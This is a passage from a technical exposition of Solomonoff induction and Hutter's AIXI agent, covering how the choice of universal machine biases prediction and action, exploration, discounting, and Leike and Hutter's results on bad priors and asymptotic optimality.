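Looks and Goertzel write that the choice of language introduces a bias that "will disappear within a constant number of time steps". The theorems support a weaker claim, because they limit the total error, and therefore the number of large errors, but not when those errors occur. Hutter shows that if the total expected squared error is at most $C$, the expected number of predictions that are off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $C/\varepsilon^2$. In the first row of the table, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is about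 3,500 predictions on $V$ and 38,000 on $U$.

An environment that changes its rule late makes the difference clear. Suppose the data are 0s for $N$ steps and 1s from then on. Three hypotheses are enough for a calculation:

- A: 0s forever, with weight 1/2 on both machines.
- B: 0s for $N$ steps, then 1s. This is the truth. It takes 40 bits on $V$ and, because $U$ needs the translator, 1,040 bits on $U$.
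- C: 0s for $N$ steps, then fair coin flips. It takes 30 bits on both machines, because $U$ happens to have a short instruction for it.

For $N$ steps all three hypotheses predict 0, and the two machines give identical predictions. Then the first 1 arrives and rules out A. C now has much more weight than B, so the predicted probability of another 1 is close to 1/2. Each further 1 halves the weight of C relative to B. The two weights become equal after ten 1s on $V$, but only after 1,010 on $U$. The total squared error is about 3 on $V$ and about 253 on $U$, within the respective limits of 14 and 360.

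The whole effect of the language appears after step $N$, and $N can be as large as we like. A short program can compute $10^{100}$, and slightly longer ones can compute numbers too large for any ordinary notation, so no computable function of a source's program length bounds the step at which the last mistake occurs. An observer who compared the two machines for a billion steps would find no difference, but could not conclude that the bias had gone.

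The claim is right, then, about the total cost of a language once someone has fixed both machines. It is wrong about elapsed time.

### Choosing the machine before or after the data

The invariance theorem applies to all strings once two machines are fixed. As the string grows, the translator's length per symbol approaches zero. A 1,000-bit translator adds one bit per symbol for a string of 1,000 symbols and a thousandth of a bit per symbol for a string of a million. Sterkenburg points out that if the string is fixed first, two machines can be chosen to make the gap between its complexities as large as one likes.

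Let $x$ be a string of a million random bits for which $U$ has no program much shorter than a million bits. Define a machine $W$ that prints $x$ if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs $U$ on the rest of the input. $W$ is universal, and every program for $U$ runs on it with one extra bit in front, but $x$ now has a one-bit program. The invariance theorem allows this gap because a translator from $W$ to $U$ has to contain $x$ and so needs about a million bits.

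People who have to judge a particular data set are often in this second situation. They have a million observations and want to know which explanation is simplest, and the theorem doesn't limit how much their answer may depend on a machine they pick after seeing the data. According to Sterkenburg, for any two versions of $M$ there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge. A computable source produces such a sequence with probability 0, since both versions then approach the true probabilities. Even this agreement fails for agents, whose actions affect which data they get.

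### Looking for a natural machine

$W$ looks contrived, which suggests that some machines might be more natural than others. Markus Müller tried to make this precise in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), starting from the idea that an unnatural machine should be hard for other machines to emulate. If we feed random bits to a machine, they may form a translator that makes it behave like a second machine. Further random bits may turn the second machine into a third, and so on. If the long-run frequencies of the machines converged, they would give each machine a probability without anyone having to choose a starting machine. Müller proved that no such stationary distribution exists on the set of all machines. Smaller sets can have one, but using it requires choosing a set.

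Sterkenburg doubts that the search would help much even if it succeeded. Every universal machine yields a predictor that learns all computable sources, so an argument for one particular machine has to appeal to something other than this ability. He thinks such arguments closely resemble arguments for a particular inductive bias, which universal prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, accepts that prediction depends on the choice of machine and lists "subjectivity" among the features that help in building a general problem solver.

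A third option is to average over the machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, puts a prior over the universal priors themselves. If $H(U_i)$ is the weight of machine $U_i$, the prediction comes from

$$P_H(x) = \sum_i H(U_i)\,M_{U_i}(x).$$

With the two machines from the table weighted 1/2 each, the 100-bit source has a weight of at least $2^{-101}$ in the average. Averaging therefore adds at most one bit, whereas choosing the wrong machine could add 1,000. With infinitely many machines, the weights $H(U_i)$ must approach zero, and the best machine for a given source may have a very small weight.

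Young proves that these averages are the same set of probability assignments as the ordinary versions of $M$. One direction is easy because a mixture of mixtures is a mixture. The hierarchy therefore cannot avoid depending on a choice, and Young acknowledges that it depends on $H$ just as the ordinary predictor depends on $U$.

The hierarchy is more useful for learning from many separate sequences, such as a collection of documents. An ordinary predictor that starts afresh on each document can't carry anything over from the others. If it reads them as one long string, it may pick up patterns in their order, such as sorting. Young's predictor treats each document as a separate sequence and updates the weights of the machines after each one. If the source of the documents has weight $2^{-300}$, the extra logarithmic loss for the whole collection is at most 300 bits. For 1,000 documents, that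 is at most 0.3 bits per document on average. In effect, the predictor learns from the data which language to use, although $H$ still determines how much data this takes.

### Patterns that fix only some of the bits

The convergence theorem applies to sources that are computable as a whole, but many regularities cover only part of the data. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. A child would soon predict the even bits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the predictor will. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) explains why this matters for classification. A program that learns to recognise handwritten characters receives images, each followed by its label. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no simple or computable distribution describes the images.

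The usual proof doesn't carry over. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) compares the universal predictor $M$ with a second predictor that follows the pattern on the even bits and copies $M$'s probabilities on the odd ones. If $M$ dominated this second predictor, $M$'s total loss on the even bits would be finite. But $M$'s conditional probabilities are only limit computable, so the second predictor need not belong to the class that $M$ dominates. Kusum obtains the guarantee by changing the model of computation so that it does.

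Lattimore and colleagues found that for the ordinary predictor the answer depends on normalization, which rarely matters elsewhere in the theory. If we rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to 1, the predictor learns every computable pattern of this kind, meaning that its probability for the bits the pattern fixes approaches 1. To prove this, they consider programs that break the pattern. Cutting such a program off at its first mistake turns it into a program that prints one definite string and halts. The share of $M$ that comes from halting programs approaches 0 as the string grows, so the wrong bit's probability does too.

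Without the rescaling, the predictor can fail even on repeated bits, because some programs stop printing. Lattimore and colleagues construct strings after which almost all the probability belongs to such programs. Their procedure takes a number $n$ and starts with the empty string. Whenever a running approximation of $M$ gives one of the two possible continuations a probability above $2^{-n}$, the procedure adds the opposite bit. Each addition uses up at least $2^{-n}$ of the available probability, so the process ends, leaving a string $z$ whose two continuations each have a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. But $z$ itself is fairly probable, because a program can construct it from $n$ alone, which makes $M(z)$ at least about $2^{-K(n)}$. For $n = 1{,}000$, $K(n)$ is around 20 bits plus a constant, so the chance that anything follows $z$ is roughly $2^{-980}$, apart from a constant factor.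 Joining such strings and doubling every bit produces a sequence on which the unscaled probability of the even-numbered bits does not converge to 1.

Lattimore and colleagues asked how fast the rescaled predictor learns, and whether its total error on the fixed bits is at most proportional to the length of the pattern's program. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, proved that it is not, because the total error can be infinite even for repeated bits. The predictor can still learn, since errors can approach zero while their sum grows without limit, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. At infinitely many lengths $N$, the total error can be at least a constant times $\log N/\log\log N$. This ratio grows very slowly, from about 5 for a million bits to 8 for a trillion. If we raise the errors to any fixed power above 1, their sum is always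 finite. This result also supplies a public proof of convergence for patterns that a program can check. The 2011 proof had relied on an unpublished theorem, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of it.

The known limit for general patterns is far weaker than the one for whole sequences. For squared errors it grows like $k^4\,2^{2k}$, where $k$ is the length of the pattern's program, so a 1,000-bit translator can multiply it by more than $2^{2000}$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial limit holds for general patterns, but they prove one for classification when the rule that assigns the labels runs within a fixed computable time. The limit for squared errors then grows like $k^3$, apart from logarithmic factors. In their example, a program learns to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, and the limit no longer includes the complexity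 of a realistic distribution over films.

Every sequence with infinite total error is incomputable, and every computable distribution gives the set of these sequences probability 0. For example, suppose every even position holds a 0, meaning that the sun rose that day, while the odd positions carry unrelated information. For some choices of the odd bits, the predicted probability of a sunrise the next day approaches 1, but the product of these probabilities over all future days is 0.

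The infinite totals arise because $M$ also predicts the odd bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that online algorithmic probability, a variant that treats those bits as given inputs, keeps the total error on the labels below a constant. Hutter's agent also treats its own actions as given inputs.

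## AIXI: planning over every program that fits the history

AIXI is an agent that plans its actions over all the programs that fit its history. It gives each program $q$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, works out how much reward each plan would earn if $q$ were the environment, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted total. The planning comes from sequential decision theory, which finds the best actions in a known environment, and the weights come from algorithmic probability. Hutter first combined the two in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (March 2000).

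### Planning in a known environment

Suppose the agent knows the true environment $\mu$, so that it can calculate the probability of each percept after any history and action. It can then find the best policy by working backwards from the last cycle, $m$. In cycle $m$ it takes the action with the highest expected reward. In cycle $m-1$ it adds the expected reward of each action to the reward it can expect in cycle $m$ afterwards, and takes the action with the highest sum. Continuing back to the present gives

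$$V(h) = \max_{a}\sum_{e}\mu(e \mid ha)\,\bigl[r(e) + V(hae)\bigr].$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ the next action, $e$ the percept that follows it and $r(e)$ the reward in that percept. $V$ is 0 after cycle $m$. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax, because it alternates between expected values and maxima.

The order of averaging and maximizing has to match what the agent knows when it acts. Suppose the environment flips a fair coin and shows the result in cycle 1, then pays 1 in cycle 2 if the agent names the side that came up. The agent sees the coin before it answers, so the value is 1. Fixing the answer first and then averaging over the coin would wrongly give 0.5. If the agent must instead bet before the flip, the value is 0.5, and picking the best bet separately for each result would wrongly give 1.

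*Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Hutter's book on AIXI, compares this alternation to minimax, in which a game program assumes its opponent always makes the best reply. Expectimax averages over the replies instead. The two methods agree against a perfect opponent, but expectimax can also exploit an opponent who makes predictable mistakes.

Chess also shows why the agent must add up rewards over many cycles. If the only reward is 1 for a win, an agent that looks one move ahead sees no difference between its moves until it can win immediately. Hutter notes that it would still play very badly even if the rewards also reflected the number of pieces on the board.

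### Programs that answer actions

An agent that doesn't know its environment needs a set of candidates. In AIXI, each candidate is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. The program must be chronological: it prints the percept of cycle $k$ after reading the actions up to $a_k$ and before reading $a_{k+1}$. An action therefore "has no effect on observations made before it" (*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, 2010). For example, a program that gives a reward in cycle 1 only if the agent presses the left button in cycle 2 is not chronological.

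Without this condition, planning would go wrong because some programs would fit today's history only if the agent pressed left tomorrow. Considering a different plan would then change which programs fit the past.

To extend algorithmic probability to agents, Hutter adds up the weights of all chronological programs that give the right percepts in answer to the actions:

$$\xi(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:k})=e_{1:k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

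The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which the formula takes as given. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) points out that this is the sum that defines $M$, with actions included. Replacing $\mu$ with $\xi$ in expectimax gives the agent AIXI.

### The AIXI formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action

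$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- The last sum adds the weights of the programs that answer the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$ with exactly the percepts $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$. The cycles before $k$ have already happened, and those from $k$ to $m$ are one imagined future.
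- The bracket is the total reward in that imagined future. Past rewards don't appear, because no action can change them.
- Each sum over $o_i r_i$ averages over the percepts that might come in cycle $i$, and each maximum picks the best action for the history up to that point.
- The "arg" in front means that the result is the best action itself and not its value.

Unlike Bayes' rule, the formula doesn't divide the weights by the total weight of the programs that fit the past. This total is the same for every plan, so leaving it out doesn't change which action scores highest. The formula excludes any program that stops producing output before cycle $m$, so it ignores any rewards that program would have produced before stopping.

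In an equivalent form of the definition, AIXI simulates all programs consistent with the observations as follows. In cycle $k$, it feeds its past actions to every program and discards those whose percepts differ from the ones it received. The remaining programs keep their weights, as in prediction. AIXI then runs each of them forward to cycle $m$ under every possible plan, multiplies the reward it produces by its weight, and adds up the results for each plan. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest total, receives a real percept, and repeats the whole calculation.

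A plan here is a complete policy that can react to percepts, not just a list of actions. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, there are 128 such plans for three cycles and more than two billion for five. Expectimax avoids listing them by using a tree of possible futures, which has only $4^5 = 1{,}024$ endpoints for five cycles. Hutter proved that the policy form and the expectimax form choose the same actions.

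The formula determines an action only after someone has chosen a finite set of actions, a finite set of percepts, the machine $U$ and the lifetime $m$. Hutter expects the sets to introduce no bias if they are large and simple enough, such as all strings of $2^{16}$ bits. However, their format affects how much the agent has to learn. An agent that plays tic-tac-toe through a camera and a monitor also has to learn to see and draw.

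### Two programs and the value of trying something

An example with two programs shows how planning leads to exploration. Program $q_1$ is 1 bit long and gives a reward of 0.5 for action A and 0 for action B. Program $q_2$ is 2 bits long and gives a reward of 0.5 for A and 1 for B. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so before the agent acts, $q_1$ has probability 2/3 and $q_2$ has probability 1/3.

With a horizon of one cycle, the expected reward is 0.5 for A and 1/3 for B, so the agent takes A. With a horizon of three, it can use what it learns from trying B. A reward of 0 from B rules out $q_2$, and the agent then takes A twice for a total of 1. A reward of 1 rules out $q_1$, and the agent stays with B for a total of 3. The expected total is $\tfrac23\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot 3$, or about 1.667. Taking A three times gives 1.5, so the agent starts with B.

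| Horizon (cycles) | Always A | B once, then whichever action is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.667 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.333 |

Trying B lowers expected reward by 1/6 in the current cycle and raises it by 1/6 in each later cycle, so it breaks even after two cycles. Taking A first and B later doesn't help. Both programs give a reward of 0.5 for A, so the agent would learn nothing from it and have one fewer cycle to use what it learns from B.

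The formula has no separate term that rewards curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes exploration as a by-product of planning under uncertainty, and contrasts this with methods that give an agent a bonus for novel or unpredictable observations. Such a bonus can attract an agent to a screen of random noise, whereas AIXI only looks for information that it expects to lead to reward, and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain.

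How much AIXI explores depends on the lengths of the programs. If $q_2$ has probability $p$, trying B is worthwhile only if the horizon is longer than $1/p-1$ cycles. With the lengths above, that threshold is two cycles. In a language where $q_2$ took 12 bits and $q_1$ still took 1, it would be 2,048. An agent with a shorter horizon would always take A and never learn what reward B gives.

Hutter's convergence theorem for agents doesn't rule this out. The predictions of $\xi$ approach the true probabilities much as those of $M$ do, but only for the actions the agent takes. Good predictions alone therefore don't guarantee good actions, since an agent that always takes A can predict every reward correctly and still be wrong about B.

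### Random environments

The programs in the formula are deterministic, but they can imitate random environments by reading extra input bits, like the copying program of the toy machine. Suppose each press of a button gives a reward of 1 or 0, decided by a fair coin flip. The code for this environment takes 10 bits and reads one more bit for each press. If the first three rewards are 1, 0 and 1, only one of the eight three-bit extensions fits, so the environment's weight falls by a factor of 8, as Bayes' rule requires for rewards with probability 1/8.

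AIXI therefore also has a form whose candidates are random environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines it as the Bayesian agent for a universal mixture of all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. This is the mixture form of $M$ with actions added as conditions. According to Hutter, the two definitions of AIXI coincide if a Turing machine produces the list of environments by going through all programs.

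In both forms, a program gets no extra weight for predicting the agent's actions. Hutter mentions an alternative that still seemed possible, in which the universal prior also covers actions, and the agent conditions on those it has taken. The agent's own behavior could then count as evidence about its environment.

### How far ahead to plan

Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. If the agent's lifetime $m$ is known and finite, the obvious choice is to add up all the rewards over that lifetime. Often, though, nobody knows how long an agent will run. In the example with A and B, a longer horizon only makes the agent more willing to learn, but letting $m$ grow without limit can lead to absurd behavior.

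In Hutter's example, an agent can take $l$ days of paid holiday after $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of unpaid work. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days off, for a total reward of 100. Alternating between two days of work and four of holiday would earn 72. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for the first 100. The longer the lifetime, the later the holiday begins. An agent with an infinite lifetime works forever and gets nothing, even if it knows the environment perfectly.

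The usual remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. With a geometric discount, a reward $k$ cycles from now counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. One can think of $\gamma$ as the probability of surviving each cycle. The infinite sum then converges, but $\gamma$ sets a time scale. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines the effective horizon as the number of cycles after which the remaining rewards contribute no more than a chosen small fraction of the maximum total. For a fraction of 1%, the effective horizon is 459 cycles when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 44 cycles when $\gamma = 0.9$.

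In the example with A and B, trying B is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1/2. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the agent always takes A, even though it will live forever and could test B in one cycle.

Other discounts let the horizon grow with age. If the reward in cycle $k$ is weighted slightly less than $1/k$, an agent that has lived for $k$ cycles looks about $k$ cycles ahead. Hutter compares this to people, who seldom plan for more years than they have lived. He favours the weight $2^{-K(k)}$, which gives a horizon that grows faster than any computable function. Whoever sets the rewards can then mimic a more short-sighted discount by making later rewards smaller. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of discount matters much once the horizon is large, or would turn out to be a central problem for planning in general. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, still say that no unique solution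 exists and that someone has to choose a discounting scheme.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function, which assigns a value to each entire history. For a best policy to exist, this function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference. For instance, suppose the utility is $1-1/n$ if the agent first presses a button in cycle $n$, and 0 if it never does. Whatever cycle the agent picks, waiting one more cycle would be better, so there is no best policy.

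### What the programs represent

The programs in AIXI represent environments, including the rule that determines the rewards. The definition leaves out most other things that designers of intelligent systems have to represent. It has no list of objects or concepts, and Hutter writes that any ontology is "implicit in these programs". A program may keep track of positions, objects or other players on its work tape, but the planning step uses only the percepts the program prints. Logical deduction has no special role either. Hutter expects AIXI would learn to reason logically if this helped it collect rewards, but he considers this an open question.

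AIXI treats the entire history as its state. Because the history gets longer in every cycle, no state ever recurs. Even single percepts would seldom repeat in the setting Hutter considers, where an agent lives for about $2^{32}$ cycles and there are about $2^{65536}$ combinations of action and percept. Many other learning algorithms keep a table or formula that gives the value of each state, and rely on returning to the same or similar states. AIXI's definition includes no measure of similarity between histories, but AIXI can still generalize because a short program that fits the past also makes predictions for situations the agent has never met.

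AIXI favors simpler environments but has no preferred representation for plans. The formula takes the maximum over all policies regardless of their length, so a policy that would take a billion bits to write down gets no penalty relative to "always press left". The agent itself is not one of its candidate programs because it is uncomputable, as Genewein and colleagues note.

An agent could also use programs to predict its reward directly instead of simulating its environment, as Kim and Lee's AIQI does. AIQI keeps a mixture of predictors, each of which estimates from the history and a proposed action how much reward the agent will collect over the next $H$ cycles. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small fraction of actions that it chooses at random because, unlike AIXI, it doesn't plan its exploration. It can check an estimate only after those $H$ cycles,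 so it spaces out the reward totals it learns from.

Kim and Lee proved that, under certain conditions, AIQI eventually comes as close to optimal as its designer wants. Universal learning therefore does not depend on representing the world as a program, but the designer still has to decide what the programs should predict.

### Knowledge as early input

AIXI starts with no knowledge of any particular environment. Hutter argues that designers don't need to build in such knowledge, because they can present it to the agent in any format during the first few cycles. If a short program can interpret the material, the agent can use it almost at once. Let $K(\mu\mid z)$ be the length of the shortest program for the environment $\mu$ when the material $z$ is available as input. Hutter states that the limit on the total prediction error then depends on $K(\mu\mid z)$ instead of $K(\mu)$. If an environment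 takes 10,000 bits to describe but only 100 given a manual, presenting the manual first lowers the limit from thousands to less than a hundred.

Designers can also use this to compensate for a badly chosen machine. If the first percept is a translator for a more suitable language, a short program can apply it to the rest of its own code. The translator's length then no longer penalizes environments that are simple in that language. The designers still have to know which language is suitable, so they have moved the choice from the machine to the training data. Hutter similarly acknowledges that special-purpose algorithms could go into the first percept, but that it would be cheating to say afterwards that nobody had built them in. He sees no sharp boundary between implementing the agent and training it.

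The agent can also learn far faster from observations than from rewards. Suppose a task requires it to learn a rule of 10,000 bits, such as which names go with which objects. If the only feedback is a reward of 0 or 1 in each cycle, the agent receives at most one bit per cycle and needs at least 10,000 cycles. If a teacher shows it pairs of objects and names, each pair can carry many bits. Programs that contain the rule then become the shortest ones that fit the observations, whatever the rewards. The agent only has to learn from rewards to use the rule to answer questions, which takes a short program. Hutter concludes that AIXI would learn to learn from examples, although its definition does not mention teachers. He presents this as a plausibility argument, not a full proof.

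### Few data, unlimited computing

In this account, learning quickly means learning in few cycles, however much computing time each cycle takes. Hutter considers this separation of data efficiency from computing time one of the key insights behind the theory, and gives code-breaking as an example. In the RSA encryption system, anyone who knows the public key, a product of two large primes, can encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. A program that finds them by trying every possible factor is only a few lines long, so AIXI needs very little data to learn to decrypt. But for a key of 2,048 bits, the program might have to try about $2^{1024}$ numbers.

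Planning is computationally demanding in the same way. With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of 100 cycles, the tree of futures has $4^{100}$ endpoints, or about $10^{60}$. Someone who knew a computable $\mu$ could in principle evaluate this finite number of endpoints, but AIXI has to add up the weights of infinitely many programs at each endpoint.

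## In what sense AIXI is optimal, and how the choice of language can undo it

AIXI is optimal on average. If the universal mixture $\xi$ describes the chances of facing each environment, no other policy has a higher expected reward. This follows from the definition and holds for every universal machine. But AIXI can do badly in the environment it faces, and a designer can choose the universal machine so that AIXI follows almost any policy. The invariance theorem, which limits how much the language can matter for prediction, has no counterpart for agents.

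### The highest average score

To compare policies, let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the discount weights add up to 1. The value $V_\nu^\pi$ of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is its expected discounted reward, so a policy that gets 0.5 in every cycle has value 0.5. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring the intelligence of a policy by its weighted average value over all computable environments:

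$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi.$$

This sum is the value of $\pi$ in the mixture $\xi$, and AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest value in $\xi$. It therefore gets the highest Legg–Hutter score if the score and the agent use the same weights. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and note that AIXI doesn't earn the most reward in every environment. In the earlier example with actions A and B and a horizon of three cycles, AIXI tries B first and has the highest average reward. But if the true program is the one that never rewards B, AIXI collects 1, while an agent that always takes A collects 1.5.

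No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because one computable environment always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, whatever the agent does. AIXI has the highest score, but if $\gamma = 0.99$, a lookup table of its actions for every possible history of the first 459 cycles scores within 0.01 of it, although there is no general method for working out the table's entries.

The score depends heavily on the machine. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows this with a simple construction. For any environment, such as a chess game, we can define a universal machine on which the one-bit program 1 produces that environment, and all other useful programs must start with eleven 0s, followed by a program for an ordinary machine. The chess game then has weight 1/2, and all other environments together have at most 1/2,048. The score therefore mostly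 measures skill at chess, even though the machine is universal.

Hibbard also described an environment that contains a table of AIXI's possible actions in the first $n$ cycles. In each of these cycles, it gives AIXI a reward of 0 and some other agent a reward of 1. On a machine that favors this environment, the other agent can outscore an AIXI built with a different machine. Hibbard also questioned whether short programs should count most. Short programs are attractive as explanations of data, but the environments in an intelligence test are there to set problems, and longer programs can define harder problems.

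### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter called AIXI "universally optimal" and also discussed its Pareto optimality, which doesn't depend on the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every other policy is too if the class of environments contains all computable ones.

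To see why, suppose that policy $\sigma$ does at least as well as $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. They must then choose different actions after some history $h$ that both can reach. Consider an environment that first produces the percepts in $h$. If the agent then takes the action $\pi$ would take, it gets a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise 0 forever. Here $\pi$ does better than $\sigma$, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because its program only stores one finite history and one action.

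For example, "always press left" is Pareto optimal. In an environment that punishes the first switch forever, it beats a policy that switches to the right button after a reward of 0, even though switching may seem better in every way. Such environments need only a finite number of states, so Pareto optimality is also trivial for much smaller classes of environments.

### A machine that makes all actions equal

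AIXI has the highest average score whichever machine is chosen, but some machines make that score meaningless. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and acts for $m$ cycles. Leike and Hutter define a machine on which every program starts with a key of $m$ bits, one for each cycle. If the bit for a cycle is 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program.

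For every program that rewards action 0 in some cycle, another program of the same length rewards action 1. All policies therefore have the same expected reward. Experience doesn't help, because the agent can't use what it learns about the key in the first cycle to infer the bits for later cycles. AIXI's behavior then depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call the resulting weights the indifference prior.

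The construction requires a finite lifetime that the designer of the machine knows. If the agent lives for a million cycles, every program has at least a million bits. The theorem no longer applies if someone extends the agent's lifetime but keeps the same machine. Prediction has a similar weakness. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than $m$ bits, the predictor could get all of the first $m$ bits wrong without exceeding the known limit on errors.

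### A machine that threatens the agent

Leike and Hutter's second construction also works for an agent that lives forever. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always press left", and any universal mixture $\xi$. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Now define a new mixture

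$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Since $\xi'$ still gives every environment a positive weight, it is a universal mixture. Its weights are called the dogmatic prior.

As long as the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it observes. Their relative weights therefore stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the agent deviates, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so a deviation is worth at most

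$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.091. Obedience has the same value in $\nu$ as in $\xi$, so if the value of $\pi$ in $\xi$ is more than 0.1, AIXI's only optimal action is to obey.

Suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.2 in every cycle and the right button gives 1. An AIXI with the dogmatic prior for "always press left" will learn that the left button gives 0.2, but it will never press the right one because it expects at most 0.091 from doing so. This requires the estimated value of pressing left to stay above 0.1 from the start. If $\xi$ initially gives a lower estimate, a smaller $\varepsilon$ has the same effect.

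AIXI can fail even at prediction. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy $\pi$ predicts only every third bit correctly. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by flipping a coin. If it also observes the bits, it may be able to predict the next one almost perfectly and still give the wrong answers.

Leike and Hutter draw several consequences for the Legg–Hutter score:

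- For every computable policy and every margin of error, there is a machine whose AIXI does almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment.
- An AIXI built with one machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a scale that uses another.
- Any computable policy, even "do nothing", gets nearly the highest possible score on some scale.

If the lifetime is finite, every policy, computable or not, is the behavior of AIXI for some choice of machine.

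### Why the bias can last forever

In prediction, each new bit provides evidence about every hypothesis, whatever the predictor guessed. If the true hypothesis gives each bit probability 1 and its rival gives each probability 1/2, four bits are enough to overturn odds of ten to one against the truth. An agent's actions, however, determine what evidence it gets. Under the dogmatic prior, the two hypotheses differ only in what they predict for actions that AIXI avoids, so the ten-to-one odds would be unchanged even after a billion cycles.

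This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem for agents, because AIXI is only guaranteed to learn the value of the policy it follows.

Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine can run the original machine's programs with only about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, or four bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Four extra bits raise the predictor's limit on total squared error by only 1.4, but they can determine what the agent does for the rest of its life. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. Looks and Goertzel's claim that a language's bias disappears within a constant number of steps is therefore false for the agent.

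A longer horizon doesn't solve the problem. In the example with A and B, it made trying B worthwhile because the loss lasted one cycle and the benefits accumulated. But under the dogmatic prior, the expected punishment lasts as long as the benefits would.

### AIXI eventually stops exploring

One could hope that AIXI always learns to act well if its machine isn't contrived. The relevant standard is asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current position onwards. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two versions. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the difference in value,

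$$V_\mu^*(h) - V_\mu^\pi(h),$$

approaches 0 in every environment $\mu$ of the class as the history $h$ grows. Here $V_\mu^*$ is the value of the best policy. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time approaches 0, which allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. The proof applies to any Bayesian agent that starts with fixed positive weights on all computable environments, so choosing a more natural reference machine would not make AIXI optimal in this sense.

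*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a short version of the argument. In environment $\mu$, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. An exploratory action leads to a long stretch of cycles with no reward, after which the agent returns to its starting point. The later the agent explores, the longer this stretch lasts. If the agent explores in cycle $t$, the value of its policy at that moment is at most $1/t$.

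Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often. The true value of its policy at those moments would approach 0, and so would AIXI's estimate, because AIXI learns the value of its own policy. But $\mu$ is deterministic and always predicts correctly, so its weight never falls below its initial value $w_\mu$. AIXI therefore always expects at least $w_\mu/2$ from its best policy, which contradicts an estimate that approaches 0. So AIXI must stop exploring after some cycle $t_0$.

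Another environment is identical until $t_0$, but exploring after that leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI receives the same observations in both, so it keeps taking the safe action and gets 1/2 in every cycle when it could get 1. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

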